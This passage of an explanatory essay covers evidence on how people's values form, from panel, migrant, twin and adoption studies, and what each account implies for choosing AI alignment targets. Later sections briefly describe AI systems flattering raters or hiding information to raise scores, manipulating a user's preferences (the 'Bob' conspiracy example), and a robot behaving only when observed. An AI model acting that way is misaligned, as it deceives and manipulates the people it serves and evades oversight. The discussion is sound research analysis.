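These results are hard to explain on the continuous-learning account. A first child changes almost everything about a person's day, including what is rewarding, so a simple version of the account would predict a change of more than a hundredth of the scale. But the questions were about politics, and caring for a baby may change how much a woman values adventure without giving her any reason to think differently about trade unions. The estimates are also averages, so they would show no change if parenthood made half of new parents more traditional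 and the other half less so by the same amount.

### Why a steady baseline needn't come from childhood

Vaisey and Kiley interpret their findings as evidence that people settle most of their attitudes before adulthood. The panels can't show this by themselves, because they include nobody under 18 and follow each person for only four years.

Continuous learning in unchanging surroundings would produce the same steady answers, just as steady rewards from voters could sustain the politician's love of attention in the previous section. Suppose one humiliating evening lowers a man's enthusiasm for telling jokes, but his friends keep laughing at them. If he regains a tenth of the remaining loss each week, less than 1% of it is left after a year. If researchers interview him every two years, his answers will vary around a fixed baseline, giving a φ of 0.5, even though his present friends' reactions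 set that baseline.

Keskintürk similarly objects to judging the two accounts by the overall amount of change. Adults should be stable under either account, whether because early experience shaped them or because their jobs, friends and families mostly stay the same. Vaisey and Kiley also allow that settled attitudes might change lastingly if people's circumstances changed.

The exceptions in the American panels were changes that lasted, and they occurred where something in people's surroundings had changed and stayed changed, such as a new congregation or a party's new position on gay marriage. Continuous learning predicts this pattern. Someone who thinks values are fixed early can still argue that only opinions and habits moved, not the values beneath them.

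### Migrants, shocks and moves by chance

To separate the accounts, researchers need adults whose surroundings change, preferably for reasons unrelated to their values, and migrants are the obvious group to study. Lönnqvist and colleagues measured the values of Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent from Russia, before and after they moved to Finland. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite this work as evidence that migration can change what adults value. Any lasting change of this kind counts against a strict early-fixing account. It supports continuous learning in particular only if the migrants' values move towards what people around them in Finland reward. The upheaval of moving could by itself make someone care more about security for a year or two.

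Most migrants choose to move, though, and self-selection also complicates studies of careers. Bardi and colleagues measured the values of English police trainees before their training and again nine months later. Trainees who already held certain values strongly were more likely to develop them further. A researcher who only compared serving officers with the public would attribute the differences to the job, even though they partly existed before the officers joined.

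Sudden shocks avoid some of this, since people don't choose whether to live through them. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies that found changes in values after terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. But most shocks pass. If people care more about security during a pandemic and less once it is over, they may have departed temporarily from a baseline fixed early in life, or they may have learned from their circumstances twice. A shock is more informative if it changes people's lives permanently, researchers keep interviewing them long afterwards, and some comparable people are unaffected and can serve as a comparison group.

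The cleanest test would be a move decided by chance. Officials could use a lottery to send refugee families to either a devout town or a secular one, and ten years later researchers could compare people who arrived at ten with people who arrived at forty. If values are fixed early, the devout town should have changed the children far more than the adults. It should have changed both about equally if people keep learning values throughout life, provided that the adults mix with the locals. Families who later move from one town to the other would provide a second test, because adults who are still learning should start to change again.

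## What twin and adoption studies say about genes and upbringing

Studies of twins and adopted children are rough natural experiments that let researchers separate the effects of a childhood home from the effects of genes. If parents fix their children's values early, people who grew up in the same home should still have similar values decades later, whether or not they are genetically related.

### Heritability and shared environment

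Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much genes matter to any one person. Byrnes points out in *Heritability* that genes give people two arms, but the number of arms is barely heritable, because most people with fewer probably lost one in an accident. Divorce is heritable although there is no gene for it, because genes affect temperament and looks, which affect marriages. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that neglects and bullies red-haired children, where genes for red hair would count as genes for low test scores. So a value can be heritable without any gene encoding it.

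Twin studies divide the differences between people into three shares:

- **A**, the additive genetic share, comes from genes whose effects simply add up.
- **C**, the shared environment, is everything other than genes that makes siblings raised together more alike.
- **E**, the non-shared environment, is everything that makes identical twins differ. According to *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, this includes measurement error.

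Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins, then r_MZ = A + C and r_DZ = A/2 + C. Solving these gives

A = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ), C = 2r_DZ − r_MZ, E = 1 − r_MZ.

Here are the results for two invented values.

| | r_MZ | r_DZ | A | C | E |
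|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Love of adventure** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Respect for tradition** | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Fraternal twins are exactly half as alike as identical twins in how much they value adventure, so genes explain all of the resemblance. They are more than half as alike in how much they value tradition, so growing up together must have contributed.

Real data don't always fit the formulas. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports correlations of .59 and .40 for cooperativeness, and the formulas give A = .38, C = .21 and E = .41, the same shares as the researchers' own model. But for persistence the correlations were .56 and .11, which would make A .90 and C −.34. A share can't be negative, so at least one of the formulas' assumptions must be wrong for this trait.

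### What the formulas assume

The problem most likely comes from the assumption that genetic effects add up. Some genes may matter only in combination, and fraternal twins share half of the genes that vary but only about a quarter of the pairs of those genes. Combinations therefore make identical twins much more alike than fraternal ones, which can hide the family's influence. Suppose pairs of genes account for 0.5 of the differences in some value, and the shared environment accounts for 0.25. Identical twins will correlate at 0.75 and fraternal twins at 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375. The formulas then give A = 0.75 and C = 0, although the shared environment actually accounts for 0.25.

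The formulas also assume that people choose partners at random. When couples resemble each other, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas count the extra resemblance as an effect of the home. If fraternal twins shared 60%, a value with a true A of 0.5 and a true C of 0 would correlate at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.30 in fraternal twins, giving an apparent C of 0.1. This matters a good deal for political values, because partners tend to have similar ones. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58.

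A more common objection is that identical twins are treated more alike than fraternal twins. Counting the resulting similarity as genetic is an error only if people treat identical twins alike because they know the twins are identical. If parents treat them alike because they behave alike, the similarity should count, since heritability includes the effects genes have through other people. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations of why twins resemble each other politically, and found little support for them. As another check, *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism in twins who grew up apart, close to the 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women in a large study of twins and their relatives.

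Adoption studies avoid the problem of gene combinations. Adoptive siblings share a home but are no more closely related than strangers, so any resemblance between them estimates C directly, though less exactly because agencies don't place children entirely at random. According to *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, researchers also need adopted or fostered children to distinguish culture from genes when parents pass on their culture at a rate that looks just like genetic inheritance.

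Byrnes concludes from adoption studies that C, the effect of shared environment, is close to zero for adult personality. For example, knowing that adoptive parents divorced or had drug problems helps little in predicting how anxious their adopted child will be at forty.

### Twin studies of values

Values needn't follow the same pattern as personality. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and sorted the results into Schwartz's four broad groups of values. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment generally had weaker effects. Typical heritability may be lower than that range suggests, because it excludes nonsignificant estimates.

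The balance between genes and upbringing seems to change with age, at least for political attitudes. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) combined data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. They found no genetic influence before adulthood. Between the ages of 9 and 17, the shared environment, including what parents teach, accounted for a growing share of the differences. But among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, genetic influence was sizeable, and it remained so throughout adulthood. This suggests that parents don't permanently fix their children's political attitudes.

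Kandler and colleagues expected a similar rise in genetic influence but did not find one. They studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, and measured two political outlooks. Authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, order and established conventions, and social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. Genetic influence did not differ significantly between the age groups for either outlook. For authoritarianism, the older groups showed a significant influence from surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings. This influence was negligible at 15. Kandler and colleagues suggest this is because twins have friends in common, or because they talk about politics with each other more as they get older.

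The study also found that parents pass on authoritarianism, but not social dominance, by non-genetic means. After correction for measurement error, another 17% of the differences in authoritarianism came from the overlap between genes and upbringing, since authoritarian parents tend to provide both the genes and a strict home. The results are not conclusive about age, because the study measured each outlook with only four questions, its three age groups were different people born in different years, and its samples may have been too small to detect a modest rise in genetic influence.

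Adoptive families provide stronger evidence that parents' political influence can last. A study of 394 adoptive and biological families with children over 30 found both genetic and non-genetic influence from both parents on most of seven political attitudes. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home parents provided mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism. So the near-zero figure for personality doesn't apply to everything people value.

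None of these studies shows what makes an adult's views change. *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* (Dolan, 2024) describes research by Stig Rasmussen and colleagues on 2,471 pairs of Danish twins, who answered the same questions in 2009, 2012 and 2019. Genes helped explain the twins' initial views but not how those views changed. Changes in views on social matters, such as crime and homosexuality, were associated with the twins' shared environment, while changes in economic views were associated with both shared and individual experiences.

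The Danish twins were between about 19 and 39 at the start, so the "shared environment" behind these changes was probably more than parenting, and could include news and public debates that reached both twins. This supports the idea that adults respond to their surroundings. It fits Byrnes's version less well, because if adults were still settling into whatever their innate drives reward, genes should influence the direction of their changes. But most of the twins may have already settled by then.

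### Why estimates from genomes are far lower

Geneticists can also look for the genes directly. They compare the genomes of huge numbers of people, estimate how strongly each of many variants is associated with a trait, and add up each person's variants into a polygenic score. Byrnes collected figures in early 2025, mostly from a book by the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, and they are well below the 50% or so that twin studies typically find for behaviour.

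| Trait | Differences that a polygenic score explains |
|---|---|
| Height | About 40% |
| Educational attainment | About 15% |
| Personality, depression | Under 5% |

Even these scores can overstate the effect of a person's own genes. An earlier score for education explained 11% of the differences between unrelated people but only 3 to 4% of those between siblings. Siblings have the same parents, so comparing them removes the advantages of growing up in an educated family, which are correlated with the parents' genes. For height, adjusting for the parents' genes lowered the share explained only from 34% to 28%.

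Part of the gap between genetic scores and twin studies is technical. Genome studies have mostly covered common variants, and they need such large samples to measure tiny effects that they often rely on short, unreliable tests. Better data should narrow this part of the gap. But for personality and mental health, Byrnes attributes most of the gap to combinations of genes, which a score that adds up separate effects can't capture.

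In one of his examples, people can dislike an activity because it is too dull or too stimulating. Suppose each of two genes makes company more stimulating, and half the population carries each one, independently of the other. People with neither gene are bored at parties, people with both are overwhelmed, and people with exactly one enjoy themselves. Half of those with the first gene like parties, and so do half of those without it. The same is true of the second gene, so neither gene by itself predicts who likes parties. A polygenic score would explain 0% of the differences, yet identical twins would always agree about parties. If fraternal twins correlate at 0.5 for each gene, they will correlate at only 0.25 for liking parties.

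The evidence for such effects is disputed. Byrnes acknowledges that a 2015 meta-analysis of some 18,000 traits found robust signs of them only for hyperactivity disorders. He replies that it mixed children with adults, and that the family's greater influence on children would mask the effects. He and Turkheimer agree that twin studies can't be flawed enough to make identical twins' resemblance an illusion. Genes may therefore still matter substantially to values, even though polygenic scores can't yet predict much about a person's values from their genome.

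### Is shard theory a blank-slate view?

An evolutionary psychologist who has published twin studies objects that shard theory comes close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. He reads it as saying that everyone starts with the same few crude rewards and gets all other values from experience. He cites evidence that political values are about 40% heritable, and that food preferences, religiosity, vegetarianism and attitudes to dishonesty are heritable too. He also thinks the argument that genes can't locate learned concepts would, if it worked, show that genes can't build spines or retinas. Genes build these without first having to find a finished one, so he thinks they could build values the same way.

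This reading surprised Pope, but he accepted that he and Turner should have been clearer. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the differences in people's values. He said shard theory is mostly about how genes influence values, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. He saw no reason why innate rewards should be the same in everyone. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selection, which suggests to him that foxes' reward circuits already varied.

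Turner replied with the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable. He doubts that evolution wrote it into the genome, since our ancestors had little need for it. Genes could instead affect how the relevant parts of the cortex learn, or how their neurons are first connected. Byrnes made a similar point about rewards. He likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and nobody thinks he has a gene for each. But genes probably influence his liking for the chocolate through his sense of taste, and his liking for the river through his sense of beauty.

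There is some direct evidence that genes can affect values through temperament. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, calculated people's polygenic scores for neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. The scores were related to all of Schwartz's values, in a pattern that rose along one side of his circle of values and fell along the other. One inherited tendency might therefore shift a person's whole ranking of values. But polygenic scores for personality explain so little that this route can account for only a small part of the heritability found in twin studies.

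The critic's other main argument is that if genes only set up some rewards before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall as people grow up. But for many traits it rises, and for intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Pope and Byrnes both say they would expect this, because innate rewards keep acting on people all their lives. For instance, a child who would find authoritarian ideas appealing may never meet them at home, but she probably will by thirty.

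The learning rule V ← V + α(r − V), from the section on timing, shows how this could work. Let V_0 be how much someone likes an activity on leaving home, and suppose it depends only on her family. Let r be the reward she gets from the activity afterwards, and suppose it depends only on her genes. After n further experiences,

V_n = (1 − α)^n V_0 + [1 − (1 − α)^n] r.

Suppose a person's initial liking for an activity (V_0) depends on their family, the reward they get from it (r) depends on their genes, and their learning rate (α) is 0.1. If V_0 and r vary equally and independently across the population, family accounts for all of the differences in liking at first, 46% after 7 experiences and 1% after 22. Genes account for the rest, although no gene encodes a liking for the activity. This pattern resembles what Hatemi and colleagues found when young adults left home, and it occurs only if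 people keep learning.

The replies answer the objection that heritable values refute shard theory. But because shard theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, twin studies don't support it either. Twin studies can't distinguish a gene that encodes a value from one that strengthens a drive, since both make identical twins more alike. Comparing identical twins raised in very different cultures could help. If genes work through a drive for approval, both twins should be eager for admiration, but each should pursue whatever the people around them admire. If genes encode a respect for obedience, both twins should respect it even where nobody else does.

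### What a small family effect rules out

When C, the estimated effect of shared environment, is near zero, parents can't be having a lasting effect that makes their children alike. This counts against any theory that ordinary differences in parenting fix adult values early in life. The evidence is strong for personality and weaker for politics.

The twin results are compatible with early learning outside the family. If a boy stops singing because his classmates laughed at him while his twin was at home with a cold, the resulting difference counts toward E (nonshared environment) in the twin model, even if it lasts for life. But a large E isn't evidence that such events are common, because E also includes careless answers and biological accidents. In 2000, Turkheimer and Waldron reviewed attempts to explain E by measurable differences between siblings, such as how their parents treated them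 and who their friends were. According to Byrnes, none of these had an effect distinguishable from zero. If early experiences outside the home fix values, they may be too varied for researchers to identify.

Twin studies also can't detect the effects of lessons that everyone learns. If nearly all parents teach their children not to steal, that teaching explains almost none of the differences between adults, even if it strongly affects how they behave. For the same reason, studies of mostly middle-class families reveal little about the effects of extreme neglect, or of parenting styles that hardly anyone has tried.

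A small share can still matter. If C is 0.04, a home one standard deviation better than average moves a child by √0.04, or 0.2 standard deviations. That is about as much as universalism rose over ten years among the Dutch adults in the previous section.

Byrnes lists several exceptions where the family or the local culture has a large influence on adults:

- **Party and religion:** People often keep the party or religion they grew up with. The shared environment has a strong effect on which party Americans identify with, but not on how liberal or conservative they are.
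- **Accents:** These probably come more from childhood friends than from parents.
- **Education:** Most people decide whether to apply to college while they still live with their parents, who may also offer to pay.
- **Unusual options:** Parents can seed ideas, such as a rare hobby or life in Churubusco.

Traits measured during childhood also show more family influence than the same traits measured later.

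The first exception affects how finely we should describe values. Two brothers raised as Catholics may both call themselves Catholic at fifty, though only one cares much about God. A survey of affiliation would show a strong effect of upbringing, while a survey of devotion might show mostly the effect of genes.

Unusual options may also explain a puzzle about birth order. Birth order has little or no effect on personality, yet in a survey of the online community where Byrnes writes, 72% of respondents with exactly one sibling were the older child. He suggests that younger children copy an older sibling's more ordinary interests, and so are less likely to come across an obscure website they would have loved. Byrnes is a younger sibling himself, and didn't find a community that suited him until he was past thirty.

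## What an AI system should be aligned to, on each account

Developers of an AI system have to choose an alignment target before twin studies and panel studies settle how people come to hold their values, and the target has to be definite enough to train on. Klingefjord and colleagues define an alignment target as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, which is a score the system is trained to raise. If people have a few general preferences, the obvious target is one reward function per person, plus a rule for combining them. If people have many values tied to situations, the target should record each value together with the situations in which it applies.

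### One score per person

Developers of language models mostly take the coarse approach and learn from comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A program then looks for scores r such that

P(rater picks A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

and training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the same kind of score from people's actions in general.

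Suppose 100 people compare a blunt and a gentle reply to someone who wants comments on a poem, and 60 pick the blunt one. The two replies' scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A system that always maximises the score gives everyone the blunt reply, including the 40 who wanted the gentle one.

Learning a separate reward function for each person would fix this, as long as each person can get a different reply. But some decisions have to be the same for everybody, such as whether the system explains how to make a weapon, and for these developers must combine the reward functions. People's utilities have no common unit, so developers can't simply add them up. They could rescale each person's scores so that the person's best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With only two options, though, adding the rescaled scores amounts to a majority vote, which ignores how strongly anyone feels.

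The split might also come from the situation. Perhaps nearly everyone wants bluntness before sending a poem to a magazine, and gentleness when the poem is about a friend who has died. The program scores each answer within a particular conversation, so it can learn this difference if the raters saw the whole conversation. If they saw only the poem, the difference is lost in the pooled score.

### Named values with learned weights

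A single score doesn't show which values produced it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) keeps the values separate and names them. Its program first learns from experts' comparisons how well each option serves each value. It then estimates from a person's choices how much weight that person gives to each value.

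In their example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Through the city centre** | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| **By highway** | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver cares more about speed than fuel, but she takes the highway even though it is slower, because it saves so much fuel. A program that only ranked her values would predict the wrong route.

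The method worked well on simulated firefighters, who weighed good professional practice against saving as many lives as possible. The program recovered their weights to within about 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of their preferences between pairs of action sequences. But these firefighters followed the model's assumptions exactly, and the program had access to their complete decision rules instead of a sample of their behaviour.

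A simulation of drivers in Shanghai was less reassuring. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet its routes served all three values almost exactly as well as hers. Faster roads also tended to save fuel, so nobody could tell from her choices which of the two she cared about. The error would matter if the city opened a fast road on which cars burned more fuel, because the program might steer her away from it even though she would have liked it.

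This target is easier to inspect than a single score, but it is still coarse. It gives each person one fixed set of weights, so it couldn't represent the woman who values company more when her friends are already there. It also requires developers to agree on a list of values in advance, and everyone to mean roughly the same thing by each value's name.

### How a moral graph is made

Klingefjord and colleagues designed an alignment target, called a moral graph, for people whose values depend on the situation. They define a value more narrowly, so the graph leaves out cravings, such as for a donut.

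In their trial, 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and politics, each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about a time they had lived by that belief, or about someone they admired for it and what that person would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit their cards, and 97% of them ended up with one.

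The cards were often easier to reconcile than the slogans. For example, a chatbot could satisfy both the participant who wanted it to help the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective and the one who wanted it to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda.

The next step was to decide which values should take priority. GPT-4 looked for pairs of cards in which one might be a wiser version of the other, and wrote a story about someone who moved from the first value to the second in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the character had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value might clarify what really mattered about the old one, or balance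 it against another concern. When a majority agreed that the character had become wiser, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new.

Finally, PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, picked the winning values for each context. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A simple count would rank A and D equally, since each was judged wiser than one other value. PageRank ranks D higher because A was itself judged wiser than B. It adds to each value's score part of the score, usually 85%, of the value it was judged wiser than. If B has a score of 1, A gets 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, and D gets 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57.

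### What the trial found

The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value was fairly placed. The arrows formed only one small loop, in which each value counted as wiser than the one before it, so people's judgements were largely consistent with one another. Participants also rated the process more highly than one that has people vote on short statements and had produced principles like "The AI should be fun."

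Klingefjord and colleagues hoped the graph would identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. In 60 of the interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it is a single example, and only about 13 of those 60 interviews produced that value.

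The stories are a more serious weakness, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change sound like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have been judging how persuasive a story was. Researchers could check by showing half of the participants a story in which the character changes in the opposite direction. If most of that half also thought the character had become wiser, the arrow would be weak evidence of which value is wiser.

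Another result seems to count against the fine-grained account. Participants saw a mixture of values from all three questions and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected values from their own question 38.2% of the time and values from the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But if a value that someone expressed about homework is just as useful for a question about abortion, it may not be closely tied to its situation. The test can't settle this, because the program had already selected values that resembled the participant's own.

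To use the graph, a chatbot would identify the context at each point in a conversation and look up the winning value. If a user who wanted advice began to panic, the chatbot would switch to a different value. This limits how far the system can push any one value, but a chatbot that misreads the context will apply the wrong one. The trial didn't include training a model on the graph, so people's satisfaction with the process isn't evidence that they would like the resulting chatbot.

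### Aligning institutions as well

Edelman and colleagues, including Klingefjord and Lowe, want to align institutions at the same time as AI systems, which they call full-stack alignment. Otherwise, a chatbot could follow a moral graph perfectly while its owner judged it only by the hours people spent with it. In their example, a user wants meaningful connection. The platform measures this as daily active users, advertisers measure it as ad impressions, and the stock market measures it as quarterly revenue, which doesn't show whether a user has made close friends or just can't stop scrolling.

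Edelman and colleagues want every level to use "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value, why people hold it and how it relates to their other values. Preference rankings leave out these reasons. A written list of principles can include the reasons, but it has no fixed structure for applying the principles. Suppose a system has the instruction "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't determine which response is helpful.

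The moral graph is one example of a thick model. Other thick models would represent shared norms, such as applauding after a performance, which a collection of individual values can easily leave out.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. *Constructive Alignment* objects that their proposal describes how the levels should fit together but includes no method for training or controlling a system so that they do. Incentives are also a problem, because a company that makes money from compulsive scrolling may already understand that its users want friends, and a better description of their values wouldn't give it a reason to change.

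### The case for learning from plain preferences

Smart and colleagues object to utility maximisation more generally, arguing that using it commits researchers to seeing values as individual, static and reducible to a single quantity. They also found that 91% of the papers they read didn't refer to any specific group whose values an AI system should follow.

The objection to maximisation goes too far. A weighted sum of a hundred values is also a utility function, and a reward model can score the same answer differently in different conversations. Even the moral graph is meant to become an objective function. Their complaint about whose values count is harder to answer. They quote a well-known paper on training language models from human feedback, which concedes that its method matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the developers' own raters and researchers. They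 also describe a trend toward replacing human raters with AI models, which makes it even less clear whose values the system is learning.

Still, simple preference learning has advantages. Developers can measure how well it works by holding back some comparisons and checking how many of them the reward model predicts. It is much harder to check whether one value is wiser than another. Preference learning also scales well. Klingefjord and colleagues grant that it has worked for models as large as GPT-4, and a rater can compare many pairs of answers in the 15 minutes that one of their interviews takes.

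Preference learning also needs no agreed list of values. Two raters who disagree about what fairness means may still agree about which of two answers is better. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide which comparisons to collect, which requires some idea of what people value. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, for instance, you have to ask about cases in which telling the truth would put them at a disadvantage. They are right, but people can agree that a question is worth asking even if they disagree about the answer.

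For everyday requests, comparisons that include the whole conversation may capture much of what a fine-grained account requires. A moral graph seems most useful for contested questions, where people will want to know why the system answered as it did. The best test would be to train one model on each target and see which model's answers the same people endorse in situations that neither target covered.

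### When a snapshot is good enough

The right target also depends on when people's values form. If they settle early, a careful record of a woman's values at thirty should stay accurate for the rest of her life, but a record of the whole population's values would still go out of date as new generations replaced old ones.

If people keep learning values throughout life, a record of each person's values also goes out of date, though perhaps slowly. At the rate universalism rose among the Dutch adults, a target that developers updated every five years would lag by about 0.1 standard deviations at most. That rate is an average, and some people will change much faster.

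Updating after every conversation could make things worse, because the system would often be following noise. Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict their participants' choices about the kidney patients. The models' error rates were 5 to 16% higher for participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, and the error rates rose over time.

People also act against their values without giving them up. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, imagine an employee who values honesty, but whose manager tells her to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. An assistant that learned from her behaviour that week might infer she no longer cares much about honesty. It would do better to wait to see whether she is open with the client after the negotiation.

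But waiting too long can also do harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. The man who stopped singing after his classmates laughed at him might enjoy it now, but if his assistant has recorded that he dislikes singing, it will never suggest an evening with friends who sing, and he will never find out. A snapshot of his values can therefore help keep itself accurate, which would make them look more settled than they are.

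### When the system can move the target

A system that people talk to every day is also part of the surroundings that shape them. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither result shows a lasting change in values. To find one, researchers would have to question people again long after they stopped using a system.

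*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system could learn to change people's preferences without anyone intending it to. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He scores the first batch −100 and each later batch 100.

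Suppose that leaving Bob alone always scores 0. Showing him one batch then scores −100, two batches score 0, three score 100 and ten score 800. A system that maximises his satisfaction over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

The result depends on which version of Bob does the scoring.

| Whose judgement counts | Total for three batches | What the system does |
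|---|---|---|
| **Bob at each moment** | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Converts him |
| **Bob at the end** | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Converts him |
| **Bob at the start** | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leaves him alone |
| **Every possible Bob, who must all agree** | −300 for one, 300 for the other | Leaves him alone |

Letting Bob judge at the end resembles the usual way of training language models, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore score higher by flattering them or hiding information.

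Using Bob's judgement at the start protects him here, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him theories and try to win him back if he lost interest. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system that served this ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep encouraging him even after he came to hate it.

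Requiring every possible Bob to agree is the most cautious rule, but it would also forbid a lot of teaching. All the scores could stay the same if the story were about piano lessons, which Bob dislikes at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that this change can make the influence seem desirable, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine which kinds of influence are acceptable.

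Making the system less far-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. If it planned only one step ahead, it would have no reason to convert Bob. But a video site that did the same would show people clickbait, because the clicks come immediately and the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

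*Constructive Alignment* treats some influence as unavoidable and proposes limits on it. The system would try to improve a person's well-being, but could use only plans that kept certain harms below a set level. One limit is on conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term commitments, and another is on how much she would object, looking back, to the whole course of events. Bob would look back on his conversion with delight, so the second limit would not protect him. He would also need the proposal's limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, and someone would still have to decide how much manipulation is too much.

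Edelman and colleagues suggest that a change in values can count as an improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Bob would insist that his new value does this. A moral graph would at least let other people read the story of his conversion and judge whether he had become wiser. But their judgement would be less useful if they had all spent years talking to the same system.

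On the fine-grained account, a system can influence people's choices without changing any of their values. The woman who prefers to go out when her friends are around will say yes more often if an assistant asks her when they are, though her values haven't changed and the assistant hasn't told her anything false. A limit on how much a system may change people's values wouldn't cover this unless it also covered when and how the system asks.

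### Children and chatbots

Many children now use chatbots, which matters most if values are fixed early. A chatbot could then do little to change a forty-year-old's values, but what a ten-year-old learned from it might still guide her at fifty. If people keep learning values throughout life, the chatbot's influence should fade once she stops using it, unless she replaces it with something similar.

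Byrnes attributes parents' small lasting effect on personality partly to how late and inaccurate their rewards are. A chatbot can respond within seconds to whatever a child types, so we can't assume its effect would be as small. If Byrnes is right about approval, the chatbot's praise will matter mainly to children who admire it.

Twin studies would miss the effect if nearly every child used similar chatbots, just as they miss the effect of teaching children not to steal. Researchers would need to compare children who use chatbots with children who don't, preferably assigned by lottery, and follow both groups into adulthood.

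The early-fixing account also gives developers no obvious target for a system that serves a child. An adult's current values are a fair target for a system serving that adult, but a ten-year-old's values are still forming. A system that served whatever she wanted now might make those wants permanent, and one that served her parents' values would be trying to decide hers for her.

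## How AI systems acquire values in training

Children acquire values without anyone choosing an alignment target for them, and Pope and Turner think AI developers can learn from this. According to shard theory, simple rewards and years of experience reliably produce people who care about one another. If so, developers might be able to train an AI system to care about people by choosing its rewards and experiences well, without first fully describing human values.

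Byrnes agrees that human values grow out of reward, but he thinks the outcome depends on which rewards. In his account, people care about others largely because of sympathy reward and approval reward. AI systems that learn by reinforcement have neither, and their rewards almost always depend only on what they do. He imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to want people to notice it following the rules, not to become proud of following them, so it would have no reason to behave when nobody is looking. Approval reward, by contrast, affects people even when nobody would find out what they did.

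The main question is whether learning from reward commonly leads to caring about others, or does so only with the unusual rewards that evolution gave people. Byrnes has known sociopaths who learned the usual concepts without coming to care about others, which supports the second answer. Pope and Turner could reply that developers could give AI systems social rewards too.

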